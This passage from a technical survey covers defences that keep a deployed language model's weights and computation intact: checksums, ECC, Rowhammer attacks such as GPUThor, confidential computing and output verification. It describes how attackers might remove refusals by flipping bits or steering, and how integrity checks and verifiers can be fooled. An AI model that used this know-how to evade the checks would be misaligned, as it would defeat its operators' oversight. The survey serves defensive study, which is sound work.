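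Those attacks aimed to ruin the network's accuracy. Refusal may depend on fewer weights than accuracy does, which would make selective checking more attractive. But an attacker who learns which layers the operator checks has a reason to look for other layers to attack.

### Earlier defences for small networks

Researchers had already tried to reduce the overhead of repeated checks before they turned to language models. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) compares very little data in each check. It is designed to protect image classifiers with 8-bit weights from an attack that flips a few bits, nearly always the most significant bit of a weight, which changes the weight by 128.

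RADAR divides the weights into groups and uses a secret key to decide whether to add or subtract each weight. It calls the total $M$ and keeps only two bits of it:

$$S_A=\left\lfloor \frac{M}{256}\right\rfloor \bmod 2,\qquad S_B=\left\lfloor \frac{M}{128}\right\rfloor \bmod 2.$$

Flipping one most significant bit always changes $S_B$. Flipping two leaves $S_B$ unchanged but changes $S_A$, unless the flips move the total in opposite directions and cancel out. The check misses such pairs, but the secret signs make them hard for an attacker to choose. RADAR also builds each group from weights that lie far apart, so the attacker does not know which weights share a group.

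On ResNet-18, which has about 12 million weights, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips. It added 1.8% to the running time, compared with about 10% for a CRC. Its reference values took up 5.6 kilobytes, small enough to fit in on-chip memory, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker can't alter.

RADAR's overhead is low because it is designed for a known form of attack. A two-bit signature has only four possible values, so if an intruder rewrote one group at random, its signature would still match about a quarter of the time. An edit spread over many groups would almost certainly cause a mismatch in at least one of them, but RADAR was not designed to give the assurance of a cryptographic hash.

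NeuroPots reduced the number of weights to check. Liu, Yin and colleagues amplified a few neurons so that the weights attached to them looked like the best targets for an attacker who wanted to ruin accuracy. The server then checked only these decoy weights, about 0.5% of the weights in one network. In the main tests, these checks detected every simulated attack, including those in which the attacker knew that decoys existed but not where they were. Adding the decoys lowered accuracy by up to two percentage points.

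An attacker who knows exactly where the decoys are can avoid them. Liu, Yin and colleagues responded with a stronger version that also made some ordinary neurons less sensitive. In a small network, this raised the number of flips such an attacker needed from 14 to as many as 243. *Crossfire* (2025) still criticises NeuroPots because it misses changes outside the decoys and so cannot certify that a repaired model is back in its original state. Decoys designed to attract an attacker who wants to ruin accuracy may also fail to attract one who wants to remove a language model's refusals.

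### Using the model to check itself

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) applies repeated checks to language models without hashing the weights. It runs the clean model once on a fixed test input to generate a single token, and stores the numbers that the last layer produces just before the software picks that token. For each check, the server runs the same input again and compares the new numbers with the stored ones. A changed weight usually alters the numbers computed from it, and the later layers carry the difference to the output.

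In the strictest setting, the server runs this test after every prompt and releases the answer only if the numbers match. It can also run the test at intervals. Comparing against a stored reference also helps to locate and repair damaged weights.

Tahmasivand and colleagues tested ten models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, and flipped a random bit 500,000 times in each. With a test input of 200 tokens, LM-Fix detected 91.1% to 99.8% of the flips, depending on the model, and added 1.0% to 7.7% to the running time. The abstract reports a detection rate of more than 94%, which is true on average, but the rate was not that high for five of the ten models.

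A longer test input improves detection but takes more time. With 1,000 tokens, LM-Fix detected at least 96.8% of single-bit flips in every model, but it increased running time by as much as 28.9%, on the smallest model. It detected nearly all cases in which several bits changed at once. In tests on one model with 3 billion weights, it also detected every case of two published attacks that flip between 5 and 25 bits to remove a model's refusals.

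| Defence | Largest model tested | What the server compares | Reported detection | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR (2021) | ResNet-18, about 12 million weights | A keyed 2-bit checksum for each group | 9.6 of 10 flips on ResNet-18 | 1.8% on ResNet-18 |
| NeuroPots (2023) | AlexNet, about 61 million weights | Checksums of the decoys | Every attack in the main tests | 1.1% to 9.7% |
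| LM-Fix (2025) | QwQ, 30 billion weights | The model's output on a fixed input of 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% of single flips | 1.0% to 7.7% |

The detection rates in the table are not directly comparable, because LM-Fix was tested on random flips in any bit, while the older defences were tested against attacks that chose the most damaging bits. Most of the flips that LM-Fix missed were in the least significant bits and made no meaningful difference to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity does not measure refusal, but one such tiny change seems unlikely to remove refusal.

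The larger uncertainty is whether the test would catch an attacker who knows about it. A cryptographic hash depends on every bit of the weights, whereas a 200-token input exercises only part of what a model can do. An edit that mainly affects harmful requests might therefore barely change the output on an unrelated test input. The experiments used random flips and existing attacks, and did not include an attacker who tried to preserve the test output.

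Exact comparison also requires the server to produce identical numbers each time. GPUs can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, which may happen when the server groups requests differently. The results for LM-Fix do not include a false-alarm rate, which an operator would need to know before letting it block answers.

LM-Fix has two advantages over hashing. Its detection reference takes up less than a kilobyte, so it is easy to keep somewhere protected. Because the test runs the whole calculation, it can also reveal faults in the processor's cache or arithmetic that a digest of the weights in main memory would miss.

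### Changes made and undone between checks

A periodic check can't detect a change that someone reverses before the next check. This applies to LM-Fix even when it tests after every prompt, because a fault can affect an answer and disappear before the test begins.

Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals between checks can still be safe, because bit-flip attacks are slow. They cite GPUHammer, the attack on shared GPUs, which needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce an effective flip. The argument is reasonable if an attack needs many flips and each one takes hours, because a check could find the early flips before the attack finishes. It is weaker if most of the time goes into preparation, which leaves no trace in the weights. It does not apply to an intruder in the serving software, who can change many weights at once and later restore them.

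Qi and colleagues close most of this gap by checking the weights every time the chip reads them. SILK, a circuit between the memory and the processor, looks for keyed check bits hidden in the least significant bits of the weights. This saves time because most of the check bits don't have to be fetched separately. The processor may begin work after a partial check, but no result leaves the chip until the full check passes.

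In circuit simulations, SILK added 0.41% to the time for a full read of a model with half a billion weights, compared with 1.95% for a design with separate check values. Hiding the bits had little effect on text prediction in models with up to 14 billion weights. SILK also protects activations and stored attention values when they pass through memory outside the chip. But it requires new hardware, and its security claims assume that everything on the chip can be trusted and exclude physical attacks, such as the pulses that Horvath and colleagues used.

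### When the reference or the checker is within reach

An attacker who can write to the folder or memory that holds the weights can also replace a digest stored there. RADAR and NeuroPots avoid this problem by assuming that their references are in storage the attacker can't alter. Without that protected storage, their methods guard only against accidental changes.

A keyed hash is no more reliable than an unkeyed one if the attacker controls the host, because the attacker may be able to read the key from memory, alter the checking program or replace a saved record of an earlier successful check. Spoczynski and Melara warn that servers may save verification results because checking takes so long, and that these records can become outdated or be targeted themselves.

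### When the weights are intact

An attacker may also change something other than the weights, such as the instructions for running the model. Some developers compile the model and these instructions into a standalone program. *BitShield* reports that defences built for models in ordinary machine-learning software fail to protect these programs from flipped bits, because compilation creates new places to attack. The operator therefore has to verify the program as well as the weights.

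Steering passes every check of the weights, including attestation, because it alters only the activations. LM-Fix might detect an add-on that applies the same change to every input, because the add-on would also alter the activations for the test input, but Tahmasivand and colleagues tested it only on flipped bits. An add-on that acts only on certain requests could leave the test output unchanged.

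## Protecting memory with error correction and encryption

A stored digest can protect only data whose correct value is known in advance, so it cannot protect activations or stored attention values. Memory hardware can protect these too, because it computes check bits whenever it writes data and tests them when it reads the data back, whatever the data represent. It can therefore detect a change made between the write and the read, but not an error that occurred before the write.

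### How a code repairs one flip and reports two

Most error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit in each block of data and detects two. The extended Hamming code does the same for four data bits stored in an eight-bit word.

Number the positions 0 to 7 from the left. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and the other four hold check bits. The memory chooses the check bits so that every stored word meets two conditions. The number of ones is even, and the positions of the ones, written in binary and combined with XOR, give zero. (XOR compares numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1.)

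The data 0000 produce the word 00000000. The data 1000 produce 11110000, which has ones at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and

$$0\oplus1\oplus2\oplus3=0.$$

There are 16 valid words, and any two of them differ in at least four positions. Suppose that the memory stores 00000000 and some of its bits then flip:

| Flips | Word read | Number of ones | XOR of positions | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
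| One | 00000100 | Odd | 5 | Flips position 5 back | 00000000, correct |
| Two | 11000000 | Even | 1 | Reports an uncorrectable error | No data returned |
| Three | 11100000 | Odd | 3 | Flips position 3 | 11110000, wrong |
| Four | 11110000 | Even | 0 | Accepts the word | 11110000, wrong |

An odd number of ones points to a single flip, and the XOR of their positions gives the position of the flipped bit. After two flips, the number of ones is even but the XOR is not zero. The word is then equally close to several valid words, so the memory has no way to recover the one that was stored.

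Three flips produce the same bits as a single flip in a different valid word. Here 11100000 differs from 11110000 by one bit and from the original by three, so the memory wrongly corrects it to 11110000. All three flips hit check bits, so the data were intact until the correction changed them. Four flips can turn one valid word into another without raising an error.

Designers accept these failures because accidental flips are rare. If each bit flips independently with a small probability $p$, the chance of three flips in a block is proportional to $p^3$, which is tiny. This argument fails if someone can cause many flips or choose where they occur.

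### GPUHammer and the advice to switch on ECC

Attacks on GPUs tested ECC in this way in 2025 and 2026. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused eight bit flips in four banks, or sections, of the memory on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card. One flip was enough to cause the collapse in accuracy that Eclypsium reported.

Each flip was the only one in its block, so ECC could correct them all. The researchers recommended enabling ECC, which slows the card by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of its memory. Nvidia agreed, saying in a July 2025 notice that the researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre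 products from seven families.

This was reasonable advice against an attack that produced about 16 bit flips per gigabyte. Three later attacks on the same model of card produced 18, 45 and 758 per gigabyte, and ECC still stopped them. But GPUHammer had already warned that future attacks might flip several bits at once and get past the ECC built into newer memory chips.

### GPUThor and the failure of that advice

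In August 2026 the Toronto group published a much stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They first tested four workstation cards with ECC off and counted how many bit flips fell in the same 16-byte block, which they infer is the unit Nvidia's ECC protects.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips in a 16-byte block | Triple flips in a 16-byte block |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
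| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The researchers attacked four banks on each card, so the rates per gigabyte are extrapolations.

The number of flips largely explains the double flips. If $n$ flips fall at random among $m$ blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2m}.$$

On the A5000, the four banks held about 16.8 million blocks and suffered 94,389 flips. Chance alone would produce about 266 pairs, and the researchers found 306. Their run of the older GPUHammer attack on the A6000 produced only 22 flips in four banks, and the same formula gives less than one chance in 100,000 of even one pair. Because the expected number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, ECC can seem completely reliable against one attack and fail against a stronger one.

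The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the company that rented them the other cards did not allow it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says the attack took over the host computer from all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only for the A6000. For the other three, the evidence is bit flips that this kind of ECC could not correct.

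The Hacker News reported that a day's attack on one bank of the A6000 with ECC on caused 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The paper reports 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption across four banks, with an average of about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each uncorrectable error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to deny service.

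As in the three-flip example above, the silent corruption occurred when three bits flipped in one block and the ECC changed a fourth and reported a successful correction. Lin and colleagues found that even when the ECC detected an error, programs on the card could keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before the card stopped them.

With ECC on, the researchers gained full control of the host using either kind of error. The uncorrectable errors worked only with the IOMMU off, but the silent corruption worked with it on. This weakens the assumption that a correctly configured IOMMU will keep a hostile program on the GPU away from the host and its checking code. But the attack took about four days to prepare, and the attacker was the card's only user, so the demonstration does not show one tenant taking over from another with ECC on.

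The researchers did not try to remove a language model's refusals. Known attacks on refusal require flipping particular bits, which an attacker may be unable to do even with a high flip rate. An attacker who controlled the host would not need bit flips, because they could rewrite the weights directly.

### Nvidia's revised advice and the memory not shown vulnerable

Nvidia issued a second notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, summarised it for the sites that run its machines. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defence. It also advises operators to verify that the IOMMU is working, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how they share GPUs. For higher assurance, it recommends data-centre products.

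According to OSG, Nvidia says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. "Substantially limit" is safer to rely on than "block", since one of the two takeovers worked with the IOMMU on.

Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards they tested. CyberInsider (2026) reports a similar statement from Nvidia about GDDR6X and HBM2e, and The Next Web also includes GDDR7. Data-centre GPUs for large models mostly use HBM, so these experiments do not show that the servers behind the leading chatbots are vulnerable.

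They do not show that those servers are safe either. The researchers developed the attack for one generation of cards, and a version adapted to other memory might do better. HBM3 and GDDR7 also have error correction inside the memory chip, which can hide single flips from anyone testing them. The Next Web raises the possibility of a takeover on the A100, an older data-centre GPU. The paper says only that triple flips would defeat the A100's ECC, because it is of the same class. The GPUHammer researchers tested an A100 and found no flips.

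An operator can check the ECC records for signs of an attack, because a sudden rise in corrected errors is unusual. But Lin and colleagues report that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising. The card also retires a damaged row of memory only after an uncorrectable error, so silent corruption does not trigger this response. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger codes such as Chipkill and changes to memory chips that would prevent the flips. A stronger code uses more storage and memory bandwidth, and still fails beyond some number of flips.

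### What a keyed code guarantees

An error-correcting code is guaranteed to detect only up to a fixed number of bit flips. Like a plain checksum, it uses no secret, so an attacker who can choose which bits to flip can turn one valid word into another.

A message authentication code, the keyed hash described in the previous section, gives a different guarantee. If the memory stores a 64-bit authentication value with each block, someone who changes a block without the key has one chance in $2^{64}$, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$, of matching its value. That chance doesn't depend on how many bits the attacker flips or which ones. As in SILK, the value must also depend on the block's position and version.

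An authentication code does not show which bits changed, so it can't repair them as directly as ECC can. The two work well together because ECC repairs accidental flips and the authentication code checks the result. In the GPUThor case, an authentication code would almost certainly have rejected the wrongly repaired block, but the attacker could still have forced errors and interrupted the service.

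Lin and colleagues list SafeGuard and CSI:Rowhammer, two published designs for protecting memory integrity, among the defences that could detect this kind of corruption. They note that how Rowhammer defences affect GPU speed and storage is still largely unexplored. SILK's low overhead in simulation depends on a circuit that existing GPUs lack.

### Why encryption alone does not stop a fault

Encryption hides data from anyone without the key. To detect changes, the system must also authenticate the data, because almost any altered ciphertext still decrypts without an error.

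The effect of a memory fault on the decrypted data depends on the type of encryption. A block cipher such as AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time. When memory encryption applies the cipher directly to each block, flipping one encrypted bit garbles all 16 bytes, leaving half of the decrypted bits wrong on average. The processor then computes with the garbled numbers as usual. Other types of encryption combine the data with a secret stream of bits, so flipping an encrypted bit flips only the same bit in the decrypted data.

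Garbling prevents an attacker from choosing the new value of a weight, but it can make the damage worse. Take bfloat16, a common format that uses 16 bits per weight. One block holds eight weights, and a fault replaces them all with effectively random bits. About a quarter of random bfloat16 values are larger than $10^{19}$ in size or invalid, so the chance of at least one such value in the block is about

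$$1-0.75^8\approx 90\%.$$

Trained weights are usually well below 1, and a much larger value would probably ruin the output. Block encryption therefore makes precise edits harder but crude sabotage easier. The effect is milder with 8-bit weights, because a random value still lies within the format's normal range.

But the FATCAT experiments, run on boards with encrypted memory, showed that imprecise damage is not always obvious. Encryption also does not protect against faults inside the processor, which works on decrypted data.

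### Confidential computing and physical attacks on it

Confidential computing aims to protect data while a program is using it, even from the company that runs the server. Nvidia introduced a GPU version with the H100, a data-centre chip. The customer's program runs in an isolated virtual machine, and the hardware blocks outside access to protected GPU memory. The processor and GPU encrypt and authenticate the data they exchange. Attestation lets the customer check the hardware and its configuration before sending a model or a prompt.

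These measures can stop an intruder in the host software from rewriting the weights in GPU memory, but they do not make that memory immune to faults. The H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package, because Nvidia judged that everyday tools could not easily reach it. ECC is still the main protection against faults there. Lin and colleagues also cite Gu and others, who found that the channels between the processor and GPU can leak data in confidential mode, although this is leakage rather than tampering.

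The GPU's security guarantees also depend on the processor beside it, as physical attacks on processor memory have shown. *Battering RAM* (2025) defeated protections from Intel and AMD using a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (2025) extracted Intel's attestation keys using equipment costing under $1,000, and showed that the stolen keys also undermined attestation for Nvidia's confidential GPUs.

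Both attacks exploited weak memory encryption. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted data, and the processor could not reliably detect when someone replayed an old block. Authenticating each block and its version would address the replays but would require extra storage and memory traffic. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from what they promise their products will resist.

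Forged attestation may matter more to a customer than a single altered block. Someone with the stolen keys could present a valid certificate for protected hardware while running the model on an unprotected machine, where they could change its weights and activations. The attack requires physical access to a server, so a dishonest host or an insider is a more realistic threat than another tenant.

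### Making a flipped weight do less damage

The defences so far try to prevent, repair or detect a change. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) instead tries to reduce the damage a flipped bit can do. It starts from the observation that some flips are far worse than others. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, flipping one bit raised perplexity (lower is better) from 6 to 428,000.

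A layer multiplies weights by activations. If a fault changes a weight by $\Delta w$, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta y=x\,\Delta w,$$

where $x$ is the activation that the weight multiplies. Language models tend to have a few activations much larger than the rest. In a small model called OPT-125M, one reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same weight error therefore does about 30 times as much damage there as it would next door.

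Liu and Chen spread these large activations over many positions. They use a rotation, a matrix $Q$ that changes the direction of a list of numbers but not its length. Writing $X$ for the activations and $W$ for the weights,

$$XW=(XQ)(Q^{\top}W).$$

The defender computes $Q^{\top}W$ once before deployment, and the server applies $Q$ to the activations as they arrive. The two rotations cancel, so the output stays the same apart from small rounding differences, and the model doesn't need retraining.

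A rotation of two numbers turns $(a,0)$ into $(a/\sqrt{2},\,a/\sqrt{2})$, so neither position carries the full value. Repeating this in stages spreads a large activation over hundreds of positions. In OPT-125M, spreading an activation of 6 over 512 positions leaves about $6/\sqrt{512}\approx0.27$ in each, close to the size of its original neighbours. The activations are no smaller overall, but one weight no longer has such a disproportionate effect. Contributions from different activations can still add up in one position, so the method does not guarantee a limit on their total.

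Liu and Chen first tested random faults, running 1,000 trials on each of four models and flipping about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits. They counted a trial as a failure if perplexity rose above 100. Without protection, Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of trials, and the other three models failed in 0.1% to 0.2%. No trials failed with the rotation.

They also simulated deliberate attackers by flipping bits in software. One attacker knew the protected weights but not the details of the defence, and repeatedly searched for the most damaging bit to flip. Without protection, eight models failed after 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, six survived all 100 flips in the test, and the other two failed after 79 and 99. RADAR's two-bit checksums delayed failure on several models, but all eight failed within 100 flips.

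A second attacker knew everything about the defence and tried to recreate a known one-bit failure in the rotated weights. This took 1,906 flips in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama 2 7B. Two flips were enough against RADAR, because the second flip kept the checksum unchanged. This attacker also had RADAR's key, which its designers assume stays secret. Liu and Chen acknowledge that the large numbers for the rotation are not a minimum for all attacks, because an attacker might be able to cause a different failure with fewer flips.

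On an Nvidia H200 GPU, the rotation increased storage by less than 0.6%, the time to process a prompt by 5.2% to 14.1%, and the time to generate a token by 0.5% to 9.8%. Much of the benefit may come from rotation in general. QuaRot, an existing method for compressing models, also rotates weights and activations, and a version of it did about as well on five of the eight models. The new method did better on the three smallest models and processed prompts faster.

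The tests covered only 8-bit weights in the main layers. An attacker could also target the scale factors that convert groups of these weights back to their normal range, and one wrong scale factor affects a whole group. The tests also did not cover the embeddings, the normalisation settings or the defence's own data.

The main uncertainty for safety is how many bit flips it would take to remove refusals from a rotated model. Liu and Chen measured perplexity and accuracy on ordinary tasks, but someone who wants harmful answers needs both to stay good, so their experiments do not measure this. The rotation also preserves what each layer computes, including the refusal direction, so it does not protect against steering.

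## Repeating and cross-checking the computation

Memory codes can't detect that the processor miscalculated a number before storing it. To find such a fault, a defender has to repeat the calculation or check a mathematical property that relates the result to its inputs.

### Two copies, three copies, or one unit used twice

Chip designers can run two copies of a circuit side by side, run three and take a vote, or use one circuit twice.

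| Method | Extra hardware | Extra time | After a fault in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies at once, then compare | A second circuit and a comparator | Very little | The results differ, but the device can't tell which is right |
| Three copies at once, then vote | Two more circuits and a voter | Very little | The two matching results outvote the faulty one |
| One circuit used twice, then compare | Storage for the first result | About as long again | The results differ, unless the fault is still present and has the same effect |

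A second copy of a language model needs another GPU, or group of GPUs, with its own copy of the weights. Comparing two copies doubles the number of GPUs needed, and voting among three triples it. Repeating each request on the same GPU needs no extra machines but halves the number of requests the GPU can serve.

Repeating a computation on the same hardware works poorly against persistent faults. *A Fast-Detection and Fault-Correction Algorithm against Persistent Fault Attack* (2021) addresses attacks that corrupt a cipher's lookup table. A chip that repeated the encryption would read the same bad table and get the same wrong answer, so the proposed design keeps redundant tables and takes a majority vote. Running a prompt twice through a language model has the same problem, because damaged weights or a steering add-on would alter both runs.

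### Why the copies must fail independently

Suppose that each of three copies fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability $0.1^3=0.001$. Now suppose that 5% of each copy's failures have a common cause that affects all three. The probability becomes

$$0.05\times0.1+(0.95\times0.1)^3\approx0.005+0.0009\approx0.006.$$

In this example, a small shared cause makes a joint failure about six times as likely. The effect is much larger for more reliable copies. If each of three copies fails with probability 0.001 and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. If 5% of each copy's failures come from a shared cause, they fail together about one time in 20,000. Removing the shared cause then helps much more than making each copy more reliable.

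A voter loses its majority when two copies fail, which happens with probability 0.028 in the independent case and 0.030 in the shared one. The shared case is worse than this small difference suggests, because a common cause can give all three copies the same wrong number, which the voter then accepts. Two unrelated faults will rarely produce the same wrong number, so the voter can usually detect the error.

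Attackers can create common causes on purpose. *Securing Conditional Branches in the Presence of Fault Attacks* (2018) notes that inducing the same fault in each duplicated instruction bypasses the protection. *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* (2023) lists further attacks that defeat redundancy by exploiting faults with no effect on the result. The comparison passes because the result is correct, and the attacker learns something about the secret key from the fault's lack of effect. These attacks matter less for a language model's refusals, because the attacker there wants to change the answer rather than learn a key.

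The independence of two copies of a model depends mostly on what they share. Copies running on GPUs in different buildings will still fail in the same way if both load the same altered file or run the same add-on.

### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplication, which has a property that makes a full second run unnecessary. According to *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (2023), the first algorithm to use it dates from 1984. Take

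$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of the left-hand matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by the right-hand matrix predicts the column sums of the product:

$$4\times5+6\times7=62,\qquad 4\times6+6\times8=72.$$

The rows of the right-hand matrix add up to 11 and 15, and these predict the row sums of the product:

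$$1\times11+2\times15=41,\qquad 3\times11+4\times15=93.$$

If a fault turns the 50 into 54, the second column adds up to 76 instead of 72 and the second row to 97 instead of 93. The error must be where that row and column cross. Both sums are too high by 4, so the computer can subtract 4 and restore the correct value without repeating the computation.

*Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) describes a version that compares only one number, the total of all the entries. Here the predicted total is $4\times11+6\times15=134$. This version detects a single fault with the least additional work, but it does not show where the fault is. Additional checksums, made from different weighted sums of the rows and columns, can detect several faults at once.

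The check needs far less arithmetic than the matrix multiplication itself. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while predicting the row sums takes about 17 million, plus some additions. The weights do not change, so the server can add them up once in advance. Adding them up again at each decode step would shrink the advantage, because the activations for a request form a single row during decode.

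Some combinations of errors cancel out. If one entry rises by 4 and another in the same row falls by 4, the row sum stays correct, although two column sums are wrong. Four errors at the corners of a rectangle can leave every sum correct. Accidental errors are unlikely to form such a pattern, but someone who can choose the errors could create one. The same is true of any checksum that uses no secret.

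A checksum can also match when the operands, the two matrices being multiplied, are not the intended ones. Suppose someone changes the 3 in the left-hand matrix to 2 before the multiplication starts. The product is then correct for the altered matrix, so its column sums, 57 and 66, match the prediction made from that matrix, and the row sums match too.

In a model, the left-hand matrix usually holds activations and the right-hand matrix holds weights. Steering that alters the activations between two multiplications therefore passes the check. The check can catch altered weights if the server computed their row sums from a clean copy and stores them where the attacker can't change them. If the 5 in the right-hand matrix later became 9, the stored sums would still give 41 for the first row of the product, but the row would add up to 45. The check would miss a change only if it cancelled out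 within a row of the weights.

Checksums need some adaptation for attention because it multiplies matrices that the model has only just computed. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) checks the product of the attention proportions and the values, and builds the check into the hardware that computes attention. *FT-Transformer* (2025) adds checksums to both multiplications in attention and to the feed-forward layers. It uses only row checksums in attention, because column checksums would use eight times as much memory.

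### Evidence from 35 million GPU-hours

The largest published test of these methods concerns training, which is likely to run into rare hardware faults because it uses thousands of GPUs for weeks. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a detection system that ByteDance used for 35 million GPU-hours. It slowed training by 0.86% and found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. At that incident rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure such as an invalid number, so an operator relying on crashes and error messages would have missed the other 15.

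AEGIS checks matrix products with row checksums, adding column checksums where it needs them. The main difficulty was that training commonly stores results in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, and the rounding errors made the two sums in each check disagree even on healthy hardware. But GPUs add up the products in a more precise 32-bit format before rounding, and computing the checksum from these unrounded values made small faults detectable. When Lei and colleagues injected errors about as large as the normal 32-bit checksum difference, this method detected 98% of them. The older method, which used rounded values, detected none and needed errors about 10,000 times as large to do equally well.

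When AEGIS finds a checksum mismatch, it saves the relevant inputs, repeats the suspicious calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the two results differ in at least one bit. Running every check slowed training by an average of up to 1.61% with row checksums and 2.35% with both row and column checksums. ByteDance achieved the lower slowdown in production by checking only a sample of the matrix products.

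Twelve of the 18 incidents were detected by repeating computations rather than by checksums. To save memory, training programs often discard activations and recalculate them later, so AEGIS can compare the two results with little overhead. In one case, a stored value had changed by a single bit and the memory's ECC had not reported it.

Repeating work on the same GPU worked because the faults, although permanent, did not cause errors every time. One faulty GPU went wrong in one of 50 runs of the same small training program. Ordinary hardware tests miss such faults for the same reason. On eight machines with a known history of silent corruption, the manufacturer's diagnostics identified two. AEGIS identified all eight over ten training runs on each, though none of its methods found all of them alone.

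Other tests during the deployment found one more faulty GPU, whose error fell outside the parts of the model that AEGIS covered. A separate system issued 21 warnings about unusually large checksum differences. Lei and colleagues traced 11 to GPUs with reproducible faults, and three came from early in training, when unusual values are normal.

This is strong evidence that checksums and repetition find accidental faults with little overhead, but much weaker evidence that they would catch an attacker, because all the incidents came from defective hardware that failed repeatedly. An attacker could cause a single transient fault in a product that the system did not sample.

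*SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, runs every operation in training twice with an overhead of only 3% to 14%, measured on up to 32 GPUs. It does this by reusing the recalculation of activations that training already performs and by filling idle GPU time. The low overhead may not carry over to a server that only answers requests, because such a server does not normally recalculate its activations, so most of the second run would be extra computation. Checksums should transfer better, since the arithmetic they check is the same in training and in answering requests.

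### Running the request again on a trusted machine

A separate verifier machine with its own verified weights can detect changes that checks on the serving machine would miss, including steering and altered serving software, as long as the attacker cannot also reach it. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model together, as in prefill, instead of generating the answer again token by token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, note that prefill often processes tokens three to five times as fast as decode, so checking an answer takes roughly a fifth to a third of the computing needed to write it.

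An operator can reduce the extra computation further by checking only a random sample of requests, but a fault that affects a single answer will then usually go undetected. The same is true when a server checks only part of the weights at a time.

The two machines rarely produce identical numbers, even when both work correctly, because the order of additions affects rounding, as it does for LM-Fix. For example, bfloat16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258. GPUs use more precise formats for most sums, but the order still changes the results slightly, and it can differ between GPU models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different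 answers.

A cryptographic hash of the activations would therefore raise constant false alarms. The verifier has to accept small differences, so any tampering with an equally small effect will pass.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares only the activations least affected by rounding. Every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest activations from the last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes them and compares the exponents, which give each number's rough size, separately from the remaining digits. It rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree or if the remaining digits differ too much.

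In tests with different GPUs and attention software, honest runs produced at most 28 exponent mismatches. Secretly adding instructions to the prompt produced at least 67, even when the instruction was only to praise tacos. Using a different model produced at least 125. The method also detected servers that used 16-bit arithmetic when the verifier expected 32-bit. It made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing some of the same error statistics, so it may make errors elsewhere. They expect small changes from further training to be much harder to detect, and found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

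Records of activations also don't show that the correct model wrote the text, only that it produces those activations when it reads the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could write the answer with a cheaper model, run the correct model over it, and submit valid records.

Karvonen and colleagues address this by checking how the server chose each token. A model usually picks among likely tokens at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the server and the verifier share the seed, they should nearly always pick the same token. For each possible token $i$, the verifier calculates

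$$z_i=\ell_i+T g_i,$$

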